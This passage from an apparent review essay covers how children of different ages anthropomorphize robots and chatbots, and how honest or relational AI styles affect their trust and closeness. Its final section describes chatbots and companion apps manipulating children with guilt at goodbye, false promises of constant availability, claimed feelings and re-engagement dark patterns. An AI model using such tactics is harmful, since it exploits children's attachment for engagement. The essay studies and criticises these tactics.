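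The alternative is that anthropomorphism is theory of mind applied to nonhuman things. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* (Hortensius, Kent and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual assumption. On this account, a child needs some theory of mind before she can anthropomorphize much. For example, a child who doesn't yet understand that people have beliefs is unlikely to think that her toy has a mistaken belief. If this is right, children with a better theory of mind should anthropomorphize more.

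### Holding age constant

The most direct test is *Mentalizing beyond humans*, a conference poster by Severson, Birch and Woodard. They asked 126 children aged 3 to 10 the same 12 questions about animals, technology and nature that Severson and Woodard had used in their study of pretending. Parents rated 18 statements about how well their child understood other people's minds. In a second study, 50 children aged 3 to 6 answered the same questions and took a test of recognising emotions from pictures of eyes.

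The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Correlation between | 126 children, parents' ratings | 50 children, emotion test |
|---|---|---|
| Age and understanding of minds or emotions | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Age and anthropomorphism of technology and nature | −0.48 | −0.38 |
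| Understanding and anthropomorphism | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Understanding and anthropomorphism, with age held constant | −0.01 | 0.03 |

In the larger study, children with better social understanding anthropomorphized technology and nature less, which would support the assumption, but this relationship disappears among children of the same age. The last row shows this with partial correlations, which measure how two things are related after removing the effect of a third, here age, from both. Among primary-school pupils, for example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more years of reading, but foot size wouldn't predict reading ability among children who are all exactly eight.

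If age were the only thing connecting understanding with anthropomorphism, the correlation between them should be the product of their correlations with age. In the larger study, that product is 0.52 × −0.48, or −0.25, which is the correlation the researchers observed. A partial correlation subtracts this product from the observed correlation and rescales the remainder, so here it is almost zero.

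A designer who already knows a child's age would therefore gain little by also measuring the child's theory of mind, at least for predicting how much the child anthropomorphizes. Even without the correction for age, a correlation of −0.25 means that differences in social understanding account for only about 6% of the differences in anthropomorphism, which is too little to predict well how much any one child will anthropomorphize.

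The result doesn't rule out a weak relationship. With 126 children, a true partial correlation anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.17 would fit the data. Parents' ratings are also imprecise, which tends to make real relationships look weaker. And the questions covered televisions and trees as well as robots, so a machine that converses with the child might produce a different result.

Tahiroglu (2012), in *Development and Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, tested 74 children aged 4 to 6 and found some evidence for the opposite relationship. In an interview, children who passed a false-belief task anthropomorphized machines and natural things more than children who failed (a correlation of 0.29, or 0.30 with age and gender held constant), but only 11 children failed. Neither parents' ratings nor a task about what a puppet could know from a partial view reliably predicted the interview answers.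 The children also described short films in which geometric shapes appeared to bully, exclude or help one another. How much they described the shapes in human terms was unrelated to any measure of theory of mind.

One significant result among so many comparisons could easily be due to chance. Tahiroglu had expected a positive relationship but concluded that theory of mind was at best a weak predictor. A separate study of 919 college students was consistent with that conclusion. Children may need a basic understanding of people before they can extend it to other things, with something else determining whether they do.

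The youngest children are particularly hard to measure. Goldman and colleagues studied how preschoolers anthropomorphize robots and found that three-year-olds said yes to about half the questions, whether about animals, ordinary objects or robots. Five-year-olds said yes much more often about animals than about objects. A three-year-old who is guessing will therefore seem to anthropomorphize objects more than a five-year-old does, and will probably also fail the false-belief task. Mixing the two ages in one study can then produce the expected correlation between failing the task and anthropomorphizing, even though the children who are guessing have no particular belief about machines.

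### Theory of mind and robots

Studies of robots give little more support to the assumption. Manzi's 2026 study tested whether preschoolers can tell what a robot likes from where it looks, and 21 of the 58 children passed a false-belief task. Passing had almost no correlation with how often children thought the robot liked the object it was looking at (−0.002), or with how often they thought this about a human face (0.002). The false-belief task was a single pass-or-fail test, and judging what someone likes is simpler than judging what they believe, so the study shows only that one kind of social understanding does not predict another.

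Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Robot Mind*, compared 20 autistic and 20 typically developing Chinese children, aged five to eight and matched on IQ. Each child chatted for three minutes with a NAO robot called Naonao. Naonao then played Sally in a version of the Sally-Anne task, and the child moved the ball. In another task, the experimenter replaced the sweets in a box with crayons and asked the child what Naonao, which had never seen the box, would say was inside.

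More typically developing children (55%) than autistic children (20%) answered both questions correctly. But the two groups had similar ideas of what Naonao was. When the experimenter asked whether it was most like a toy, a machine, a person or an animal, only four autistic children and two typically developing children chose the person. Success on the false-belief tasks did not reliably predict this choice in either group.

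With only 20 children in each group, Zhang and colleagues would have missed anything but a large difference. They also didn't give the children the same tasks with a person, so the autistic children may have had trouble with false beliefs in general rather than with robots in particular. Still, the result is a problem for a designer who expects children with a less developed theory of mind to attribute more human qualities to a machine. The autistic children were less likely to reason about what the robot believed, and they weren't clearly more likely to take it for a person.

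Two other reports suggest that theory of mind can lead children to attribute more mental states. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* cites earlier research in which three-year-olds who already had a basic theory of mind tended to describe a robot's emotions in mental terms. *People, Robots, and Dolls* (Garmon, Sweezy and Severson, 2026), a conference poster about a human, a robot and a doll, reports that children with a better grasp of false beliefs attributed more mental states when they were motivated to share true beliefs. The poster's short abstract gives no figures, so it carries little weight by itself. Still, the finding raises the possibility that a child who is able to imagine what a robot thinks does so only when she has a reason to, such as wanting the robot to know something.

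### From seeing a mind to coming to harm

Even if a designer could identify the children who anthropomorphize most, those children would not necessarily be the ones at greatest risk. For example, the five- and six-year-olds who saw the storytelling chatbot Fluffo as most human did not talk to it more than the others did.

A better theory of mind may protect children in another way, by making them less ready to follow a partner's lead. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 played a guessing game with a person and with a NAO robot. A researcher hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner always guessed first. The researchers counted the rounds until the child had followed the partner's guess three times in a row, then the rounds until she stopped following it, and then the rounds until she followed it again.

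Children who passed at least one of two false-belief tasks were less inclined to trust. With the robot, passing correlated with trust at −0.28, −0.37 and −0.22 in the three phases. The correlations were similar with the human partner in the first two phases, so the link does not seem to depend on whether children thought the robot had a mind. This is some of the best evidence for taking theory of mind into account, because a child who follows a partner too readily may also follow a chatbot's bad advice.

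But these correlations combine all four ages. About a third of the three-year-olds passed a false-belief task, compared with three-quarters of the five-year-olds and nearly all the older children. Three-year-olds also trusted their partners more than any other group did. The correlations could therefore be due to age, as in Severson, Birch and Woodard's study. Among three-year-olds, those who failed the tasks tended to keep trusting the robot for longer (a correlation of −0.42), but there were only 21 three-year-olds, and no other correlation with the robot within a single age group was reliable.

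### Thirty-five studies of children and chatbots

For language-model chatbots, the broadest evidence on stage and risk is a review. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, analysed 35 studies published between 2022 and August 2025. They sorted what the studies reported into five kinds of outcome:

- forming a social tie, such as treating the chatbot as a friend, teacher or parent (20 studies)
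- explaining its failures in human terms, such as saying that it was tired, scared or dead (12 studies)
- being polite to it while also feeling inferior to it or mistreating it (12 studies)
- confiding in it, or asking about its age and favourite things (10 studies)
- knowing that it is a program while treating it as a social being (8 studies)

Jayathilake and Ma then assigned each outcome to one or more of Piaget's stages. Friendship and politeness appeared at every stage, but romantic relationships and deliberate abuse appeared only in the formal operational stage, which begins at about twelve. Children in the preoperational stage, which lasts until about seven, largely lacked what Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness, the ability to respond socially to a chatbot while remembering that it is a machine. Jayathilake and Ma regard this ability as protective. They conclude that giving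 every child the same design is "structurally risky for younger developmental groups", and they recommend designs that differ by stage.

To explain why stage should matter, they draw on a 2025 model by San Hong, Yejin Kang and Woojin Park that applies Piaget's stages to people's understanding of AI. At the preoperational level, users treat an AI as a social peer. At the concrete operational level, they know what it is useful for but not how it works. At the formal operational level, they can reason about the computation behind it. Users move up when the AI does something their current idea of it can't explain, such as confidently inventing a fact.

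The model is neo-Piagetian because it keeps Piaget's sequence of stages but applies it to one subject, so a child's stage may not match her age. A twelve-year-old who reasons abstractly in mathematics could still have a preoperational idea of chatbots, and a younger child who has built a simple chatbot could be ahead of her. An AI that followed the model would adjust to what a child knows about AI rather than to her age or her score on the Sally-Anne task.

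The children in the review don't always respond to failures as the model predicts. A child who says a silent chatbot is hungry or dead has explained the silence without learning that the chatbot is a machine. Some children did seem to learn from a chatbot's limits and could predict when it would say it was only a language model. Children may learn about AI from a failure only if somebody helps them understand it. If children learn from failures, more reliable chatbots will give them fewer chances to learn.

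### What the stages in the review rest on

Jayathilake and Ma assigned developmental stages based on the age range each study reported, without measuring any child's stage directly. For example, they classified a study of children aged 2 to 8 as preoperational. They classified a study of children aged 6 to 13 as concrete operational, along with one open to everyone under 18. They acknowledge that these boundaries are approximations.

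The table shows the studies behind several of the stage differences.

| Outcome | Stage in which it appeared | Ages in the studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic relationship with a chatbot | Formal operational only | One study, 13–17 |
| Deliberate abuse of a chatbot | Formal operational only | The same study, 13–17 |
| Enriching conversations | Formal operational only | Two studies, 11–13 and 12–18 |
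| Giving up on a chatbot after repeated failures | Concrete operational only | Two studies, 6–11 and 7–13 |
| Recognising a chatbot's disclaimers | Concrete and formal operational | Two studies, 7–13 and 9–14 |
| Seeing it as made by humans but able to think for itself | Preoperational and concrete operational | Two studies, 4–7 and 7–12 |

In every row, the stage reflects the ages of the children the researchers recruited. The only study to report romance or abuse combined Reddit posts with interviews, and its participants were teenagers who used chatbots that play characters. It included no eight-year-olds, so it could not have found romance or abuse among them. For the younger ages, "absent" may therefore mean only that researchers did not look for these things in children that young.

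There is evidence that the pattern is wrong for abuse, at least of robots, and that deliberate cruelty to them can start before adolescence. Some of the five- to nine-year-olds who abused a robot in a Japanese shopping mall believed that they were hurting it.

The claim that young children lack dual consciousness is also weaker than it looks. Jayathilake and Ma report that children aged 4 to 7 saw a reading companion as made by humans but able to think for itself, which they count as a form of dual consciousness. Two other forms, recognising a chatbot's disclaimers and distinguishing how a machine works from human creativity, were not found at this age, but none of the studies behind them included anyone under six. Only about a fifth of the 35 studies included preoperational children, and only two were limited to children aged six and under.

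They also argue that children face the risks of confiding in a chatbot before they can enjoy its benefits, with emotional dependency beginning in the concrete operational stage and enriching conversations appearing only later. But the three studies they cite for dependency are the same three they list elsewhere as showing "intimate disclosure". The only one with younger children tested a chatbot designed to help 8- to 12-year-olds talk about their feelings and encourage them to share these with their parents. A child who tells such a chatbot about a bad day has confided in it, but isn't necessarily dependent on it.

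Most of the studies lasted a single session or a few short ones, which is too brief for dependence to develop or fade. Most also tested educational products, and 28 of the 35 used OpenAI's models, which newer versions have since replaced. To show that a single design for all ages is risky, researchers would have to compare children given the same chatbot at every age with children given a version that fits their stage, and Jayathilake and Ma report no such experiment.

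Other findings in the review depend less on the stages. In ten studies, children anthropomorphized characters that looked nothing like people, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone can lead children to do this, so making a chatbot look like a machine may achieve less than changing how it talks. This is reasonable, although most of these characters also had faces, voices or movements. In seven studies, some children felt inferior to the AI, and some in one group said they felt "like an idiot". This happened at every stage, and a child could feel inferior to a calculator without thinking it had a mind.

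### Other explanations of who is at risk

Wanting company may matter more than understanding minds. In Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, people who lack human connection have more reason to see a mind in something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) similarly suggests that people attribute minds partly to connect, and that doing so may help satisfy the need to belong. With age held constant, children in Tahiroglu's study anthropomorphized more in the interview if their parents described them as more interested in other people. Severson, Birch and Woodard also suspect that motivation to think about minds matters more than accuracy.

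A child can be very interested in people without being lonely. A sociable five-year-old with a brother and three friends may imagine that her toy has thoughts and feelings, then forget the toy when somebody comes to the door. A child who wants company just as much but has nobody to play with may depend on the toy. Both would score high on a test of anthropomorphism, and a test of theory of mind would not distinguish them either.

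Distress might also make chatbots more attractive to young people, because chatbots are available at any hour and seem unlikely to judge. In an experiment by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues, distressed adolescents were more drawn to a chatbot that spoke like a friend. In the British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli reports, children with special educational needs or serious health conditions were more likely than other children to say that a chatbot felt like a friend. Neither finding shows whether distress leads young people to chatbots or chatbots worsen distress, but both suggest that risk can differ greatly among children of the same age.

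Family relationships could matter in a similar way. Jayathilake and Ma cite studies in which children saw a chatbot as a parental figure. One was of children in China, about 14 years old on average, whose parents had left them behind to work elsewhere. Most children pass the Sally-Anne task long before that age, so the parents' absence is a more plausible explanation than an immature theory of mind.

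*Shall I Trust You?* also tested whether children's attachment to their caregivers predicted their trust in a partner. Some securely attached children were quicker to trust, mainly when the partner was human. But the researchers calculated 120 correlations, and nine passed the usual threshold for statistical significance when about six would be expected to by chance. Only one of the nine involved the robot. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a difficult home life makes a child trust a machine too much.

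Knowing about AI may also protect children, and schools can teach it, but it probably protects against some mistakes better than others. A child who knows that chatbots invent facts has a reason to check what one tells her, but knowing that a program produces its kind words may do less to stop her from enjoying them. In the review, children who could explain that people had programmed a chatbot still asked whether it was happy. Experience with technology also did not predict whether children thought that hitting the robot Momo wronged it.

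### Whether adolescents face the larger risk

If attachment is the main danger, a mature theory of mind might add to it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 American survey by Common Sense Media in which a third of teenage users found talking with AI at least as satisfying as talking with friends. Jayathilake and Ma suggest that a romantic relationship with a chatbot requires the abstract social thinking of adolescence. A four-year-old can love a toy, but she is unlikely to wonder what it thinks of her, whether it prefers her to its other users or whether it would be hurt if she left. Those questions take second-order reasoning, which she can't do yet.

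There are simpler explanations. Teenagers are interested in romance, have their own phones and can use character chatbots without a parent in the room. They would differ from four-year-olds in these ways even if their theory of mind were no better. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare teenagers of the same age who differ in theory of mind, and follow them long enough to see who becomes attached. The survey did neither, and finding a conversation satisfying is not in itself harmful.

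Teenagers may be the most likely to form a lasting attachment to a chatbot, so it is unsafe to assume that children need less protection as their theory of mind improves. A designer who made a chatbot plain for five-year-olds and more affectionate as users got older would give teenagers the most affectionate version.

Theory of mind may be more useful for deciding how to explain an AI to a child than for deciding how affectionate it should be. To understand "I can't see your drawing unless you hold it up," a child only needs to know that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. To understand "The company wants you to think I like you, so that you'll keep playing," she needs second-order reasoning. Hearing the second explanation won't protect a six-year-old who can't follow it, so she would be better off with a toy that didn't claim to like her.

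## What happens when an AI sounds less human or says it has no feelings

Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone can trigger anthropomorphism. If so, plainer words may not change what a child believes about a machine that talks. Researchers can test this by giving similar children different versions of a robot or chatbot, or different explanations of the same one, and comparing what the children think afterwards.

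Early results were discouraging. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, introduced a robot to young children either as a social agent or as a machine, then had each child play a ten-minute game with it. The introduction only subtly changed the children's behaviour, such as where they looked, and did not change whether they thought the robot was alive or could think and feel. In one older study, children still credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching someone program it. In another, they still felt companionship towards a robot after controlling it themselves.

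Changing what a robot does can have just as little effect. Goldman and colleagues showed preschoolers videos of robots that either did or did not seem to pursue a goal, and the children answered questions about the robots' biology and whether they were alive in the same way for both. But each video lasted only about eight seconds, and the goal may have been unclear to children so young.

### When an adult explains the robot

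Researchers had previously told children that a robot was a lifeless machine. This may have addressed the wrong belief, because a child can accept it and still think the robot has feelings. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, therefore told children which human psychological capacities the robot lacked.

Each of 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children that Nao could not think for itself, have emotions, be aware of itself, change as a person does or understand other people. When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, she said that "machines don't like or dislike anything". She also turned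 Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on as if nothing had happened. The other children heard remarks of the same length on unrelated subjects, such as how many colours there are. Nao said the same things to everyone and never claimed to have human capacities.

Afterwards the children rated statements about Nao from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The table gives the averages.

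| What the statements were about | After unrelated remarks | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Nao is a friend, and I feel comfortable with it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the last, which measured closeness.

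The largest change is the easiest to doubt, because an adult had just told the children that Nao could not think or be happy, and the children then answered questions about whether it could. Some may have repeated what they had heard. A second measure of anthropomorphism, which overlapped less with the explanations, also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22. But one of its statements was that Nao was like a machine, which the experimenter had also told the children.

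The feel of the conversation changed much less, by about a third of a point. Even after all 14 explanations, many of these children still felt that talking to Nao was rather like talking to a person. They also placed Nao near the middle of a nine-point scale from human to machine.

Van Straten and colleagues suggest that closeness did not fall because children of this age grow fond of many things that are not human or not alive, including television characters, pets and favourite toys. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that closeness stayed the same. The averages differ by 0.14 points, and the answers varied enough that the true fall could be almost 0.4, nearly as large as the fall in trust.

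Children may be right to trust a robot less. In the exploratory study *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction*, children distinguished between trusting a robot's technology and trusting it as they would a person. Most of the statements in the 2020 experiment were about the second kind of trust, such as that Nao was honest and could keep a secret. If a toy's maker stores what children tell the toy, a child who confides in it less has judged it more accurately.

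The researchers also raise a less welcome interpretation. Because Nao had not mentioned its limits, children who heard about them from an adult may have decided that it was hiding something. Trust also varied much more among the children who heard the explanations, which suggests that some lost a lot of trust and others hardly any.

### When the robot explains itself

Van Straten and colleagues had an adult, not the robot, give the explanations because children find a person more credible than a robot, and because a robot that describes its own limits seems self-aware, which undermines the message that it isn't.

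In a later study, *Transparent robots* (2023), Van Straten, Peter and Kühne had 276 children aged eight to ten interact with a robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted it less than the others did, and this time they also felt less close to it.

Children who heard the explanation anthropomorphized the robot less, which statistically accounted for some of the fall in both trust and closeness. They also saw the robot as less similar to themselves, which helped account for the fall in closeness but not in trust. The researchers controlled what the robot said but could not separately control how human or similar it seemed to each child, so the results are consistent with these perceptions causing the declines but don't prove that they did.

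Sample size alone may explain why closeness fell in 2023 and not in 2020. An experiment with 144 children can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary, while one with 276 can detect about a third. If honesty lowers closeness slightly, the smaller study would often miss the drop and the larger one would usually detect it.

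Who says that the robot has no feelings may also matter. A child who hears it about Nao from an adult can quietly disagree, as one child did about Robovie. Disagreeing is harder when the robot itself says it, and "I don't like or dislike anything" may sound like a rejection to a child who hoped to befriend it. If so, the children in 2023 felt less close to the robot partly because it seemed unfriendly, and a robot that cheerfully said it was a machine might lose less of their affection.

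The results of a third Amsterdam experiment don't fully match either of the earlier two. In *The wizard and I*, Van Straten and colleagues (2022) tested 168 children aged seven to ten. Some could see a person controlling the robot, and some heard the robot describe itself. Seeing the operator made the robot seem less independent and less human, and the self-description made it seem less like the child, but neither changed closeness or trust. A child can therefore see a robot as less human without liking it less, at least when the change is modest. To find out whether the speaker matters, researchers would need to have an adult and a robot give the same explanation, word for word, in one experiment. They would also need to keep such explanations separate from self-disclosure, in which a robot confides in the child, as in *On sharing and caring*.

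The results are fairly encouraging for the warm view. Children who had heard at length that Nao felt nothing still rated it 3.75 out of 5 on closeness, so honesty and friendship can coexist. But if children feel somewhat less close to a machine when it tells them this itself, as they did in 2023, a company that profits from their attachment has a reason to leave the explanation to someone else.

### Relational and transparent chatbots

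Teenagers mostly use AI through text, and they turn to it when they have something on their minds. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell them how being ignored felt.

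One chatbot used a relational style, expressing feelings and commitment in the first person. It told the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," and later, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other used a transparent style, which was kind but informational. It said that "AI doesn't experience feelings." It also said that many students feel left out in such situations and that sharing feelings clearly can improve teamwork.

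Most adolescents (66.8%) preferred the relational chatbot, while 13.8% preferred the transparent one. Parents, choosing for their child, preferred the relational chatbot by 53.4% to 28.8%. The rest of each group liked both equally. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither, nearly as many as the 35 who chose the transparent chatbot.

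Parents were more cautious than their children, but more than half still chose the chatbot that claimed to care. If a company offered the two styles as a setting, most families in this sample would probably choose the relational one.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
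| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the adolescents found the two about equally helpful, because the difference was not significant in an analysis that could adjust for age, gender and parents' education. This conclusion is doubtful because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant, and with about 280 adolescents a direct comparison of the two averages would easily detect it. Transparency may therefore make an AI seem less helpful, although 3.88 out of 5 is still a good rating.

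Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had more difficulties on average. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. On this scale, 50 is average and most young people score between 40 and 60. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. Their friendships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Differences in loneliness were too small to be reliable, and there was no clear link with depression.

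An anxiety score of 51.3 is ordinary. The unusual group is the small one that preferred the transparent chatbot, because its members were calmer than average. A parent or company cannot identify which adolescents are in trouble from a preference that two-thirds of them share.

The adolescents read roughly 175 words of someone else's conversation and didn't chat with either system, so their choice of chatbot doesn't show that they would come to depend on it. Someone with a real problem might find the transparent version cold, or might tire of hearing "I'm proud" every evening.

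The two conversations also differed in several ways, any of which could have affected the ratings. The relational chatbot used "I", claimed to care, promised to stay available and praised the student as "super brave". The transparent one avoided "I", denied having feelings and talked about students in general. The student also described the day as "awful" in one conversation but only as not good in the other.

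The study did not test the combination a designer would most like to know about, which is a chatbot that responds warmly and specifically without claiming feelings or making promises. Such a chatbot could say, "Being ignored like that hurts, and your ideas deserved a hearing." If adolescents liked that nearly as much as "I care", companies could drop the false claim without losing much of the appeal. Kim, Xie and Yang suggest testing narrower elements, such as pronouns and particular phrases of commitment.

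### Denying feelings and denying thought

An AI can be honest without denying that it has any abilities at all. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) separated thinking from feeling in three experiments with 287 American children in total, aged six to nine. In the first two, children saw pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one could use its mind to understand things, remember, work things out and make choices, another could feel happiness, sadness and love in its heart, a third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness in its body, and the fourth could do none of these things.

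In the second experiment, the experimenter also said what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. The table gives the average ratings from that experiment on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Question | No capacities | Mind only | Heart only | Body only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would you want to be its friend? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
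| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| How much would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |

Children were about as keen to be friends with a robot that could think but not feel as with one that could feel but not think. A product that says it has no feelings might therefore lose little of its appeal, as long as children believe it can think. This would help designers who want to be honest and still have a popular product, but it also suggests that denying feelings may not prevent attachment.

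In the 2020 Amsterdam experiment, the experimenter said that Nao could neither think nor feel, which made it sound like the robot with no capacities, the one children least wanted as a friend. Some of the fall in trust may have come from hearing that Nao could not think.

The experimenter told children that they could not really talk to Nao, and demonstrated this by having them say "pizza" to the robot, which had replies only for fries and pancakes. That part of the explanation would not suit a modern chatbot built on a language model, which could have replied to "pizza". A more accurate explanation might be "I can help you work things out, but I don't have feelings", although people disagree about whether such a system understands anything. Saying that it can help might also make the chatbot more appealing.

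The children judged pictures and heard about the robots one after another, which made the contrasts obvious. A child with a single talking toy has nothing to compare it with and forms her impression from how it behaves.

### Teaching the child instead of changing the machine

Adults could also leave the machines as they are and teach children about them. The 2020 experiment is some of the best evidence for this approach, because Nao behaved identically with every child and only the experimenter's explanations differed. The researchers excluded nine children who had taken a philosophy course on social robots the week before, in case it affected their answers.

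But the children answered the questions straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The experimenter also spoke up more than once a minute and Nao did nothing to contradict her, whereas a parent may explain only once that a toy has no feelings, and the toy may say "I missed you" every afternoon.

Longer teaching can also have mixed results. *A child-robot theater afterschool program* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-week programme for 38 children aged six to ten at an elementary school in Virginia. Each week the children had half an hour of lessons, partly presented by a NAO robot, and half an hour of free play, in which they could program some of the robots' speech and movements. At the end they performed a play with the robots.

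The researchers asked some of the children what robots can do and scored the answers from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). Ratings of robots' agency, which covers abilities such as making choices, fell from 0.91 before the programme to 0.70 afterwards. Ratings of robots' emotions did not fall (0.71 before, 0.79 after). In open-ended interviews before the programme, children said that robots should "do whatever I say". Afterwards fewer children talked this way, and some said that they didn't want to be mean to robots and that robots could be proud or embarrassed.

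If the results are taken at face value, the children learned that people program robots but did not conclude that robots feel nothing. They resemble the teenagers who knew that engineers had made Momo's feelings but thought those feelings counted anyway. However, the evidence is thin. The researchers interviewed 16 children before the programme and 11 after it, filled in missing answers with averages and had no comparison group. The fall in agency was significant only in a follow-up comparison.

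The programme also did not aim to teach children that robots have no feelings. In its play, a robot called Milo goes trick-or-treating and feels fear, disappointment and joy. Dong and colleagues count the children's new respect for robots as a success. A course that addressed feelings directly might do better, as the experimenter's explanations did in Amsterdam.

Teaching and plain design also work better together. A child can more easily believe what her teacher says about a chatbot if the chatbot says the same thing about itself, and she is more likely to understand "I don't have feelings" if someone has explained what that means.

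### The same change at different ages

Most of these experiments covered too few ages to show whether the same change affects children differently at different stages. The Amsterdam children were all between seven and ten, so they did not include five-year-olds who kiss their toys. Van Straten and colleagues expected explanations to work from about age eight, partly because children of that age are getting better at telling what is real in the media.

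Kory Westlund and colleagues found that, with younger children, introducing a robot as a machine before a game made little difference. But that is a much weaker treatment than explaining a robot's limits 14 times, so the children's age may have played no part in the result.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi come closest to comparing the same change across ages, and they found that the effect of age depended on what children were asked. In the second experiment, older children were less keen to befriend any of the robots, but the descriptions affected six-year-olds and nine-year-olds about equally in their interest in friendship. However, only children of about seven and older rated the thinking robot as smarter than the feeling one, and the feeling robot as nicer.

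In the third experiment, two robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, and the child chose which name to believe. From about seven and a half, children favoured the thinking robot over the feeling one. Younger children chose more or less at random. A six-year-old may therefore understand what an adult says about a robot's abilities and still not use it to decide whether to believe the robot. For a child that young, reducing a chatbot's mistakes may help more than warning the child about them.

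Kim, Xie and Yang found no link between the adolescents' age and how human the chatbots seemed to them, and preferences did not differ reliably by age. Older adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly less, but age accounted for only about 2% of the differences in trust. Since age hardly predicts how these users respond, it is a poor basis for making an AI more or less relational between 11 and 15.

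Younger children might need more explanation even if it worked equally well at every age, because they usually start out attributing more feelings to machines. None of these experiments tested whether older children benefit from a more human AI. The adolescents liked a chatbot that said it cared, but the study did not measure whether it helped them.

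## Expressions of attachment and requests to keep talking

The chatbot that most adolescents preferred both sounded human and expressed attachment. An AI can call itself "I" without asking anything of a child, but "I missed you" gives her a reason to come back, and "Please don't go" is a direct request to stay. Designers therefore have to judge expressions of attachment separately from how human the AI sounds.

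### What each kind of sentence asserts or asks

Whether a sentence is manipulative doesn't depend on whether it is false. "Your ten-day streak ends at midnight" can be true even if its only purpose is to get a tired child to open an app. "I love dinosaurs too" is false when a toy says it, but it doesn't pressure the child to do anything. Roughly, a sentence is manipulative if it gets the child to act through guilt, worry or contrived curiosity, and would stop working if she understood its purpose.

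| Kind of sentence | Example | Is it false? | Is it manipulative? | Does age change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth about the child | "That was brave." | Not if she was brave | Only as constant flattery | It changes the wording |
| Claim of feeling | "I missed you." | Yes, if the AI did nothing while she was away | It can be, because it rewards her for returning | It changes who believes it |
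| Promise | "I'm always here." | Usually, because a company can end the service | It can be, if it makes other people seem unnecessary | Younger children are less able to check it |
| Guilt or pleading at goodbye | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Something held back at goodbye | "Before you go, one more thing." | Not necessarily | Yes, if the timing is meant to stop her leaving | Perhaps, in how hard it is to resist |
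| Invitation to return | "There are two chapters left." | Not if there are | It depends on timing and repetition | Yes, because young children need help to stop |

An AI's promises to a child are easier to check than its claims about feelings. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, it broke any promise its characters had made to teenagers that they would always be there. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers AI toys, describes products that are sold as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child has no way of knowing that her companion's availability depends on a subscription. "You can talk to me again tomorrow if your dad says yes" is friendly and more likely to be true than a promise to always be there.

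Invitations to return often arrive when the child isn't using the product. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother who searched her daughter's phone and found several emails from Character.AI, with wording such as "Jump back". Companies can also build the invitation into the product, for example as a reward for coming back. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five companion apps, found game-like features and many "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users against their own interests. So even if a chatbot speaks plainly, the app around it could still pressure the child to return.

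### Confiding in children and repaying them

Telling a child a secret can also make an indirect claim on her, because she may feel that she owes a secret in return, or at least her loyalty. *On sharing and caring* tested whether a robot gets closer to children by confiding in them. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 293 children aged seven to ten each spent three or four minutes asking a Nao robot eight set questions, such as how old it was and whether it had brothers and sisters.

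For half the children, Nao answered with neutral facts, for example that newer robots would come but no younger ones. For the other half, it revealed weaknesses, saying that the researchers would replace it with a newer robot if it began to malfunction. It also marked these answers as special with phrases like "I usually don't talk about this, but". Separately, the researchers varied whether Nao asked the child anything in return.

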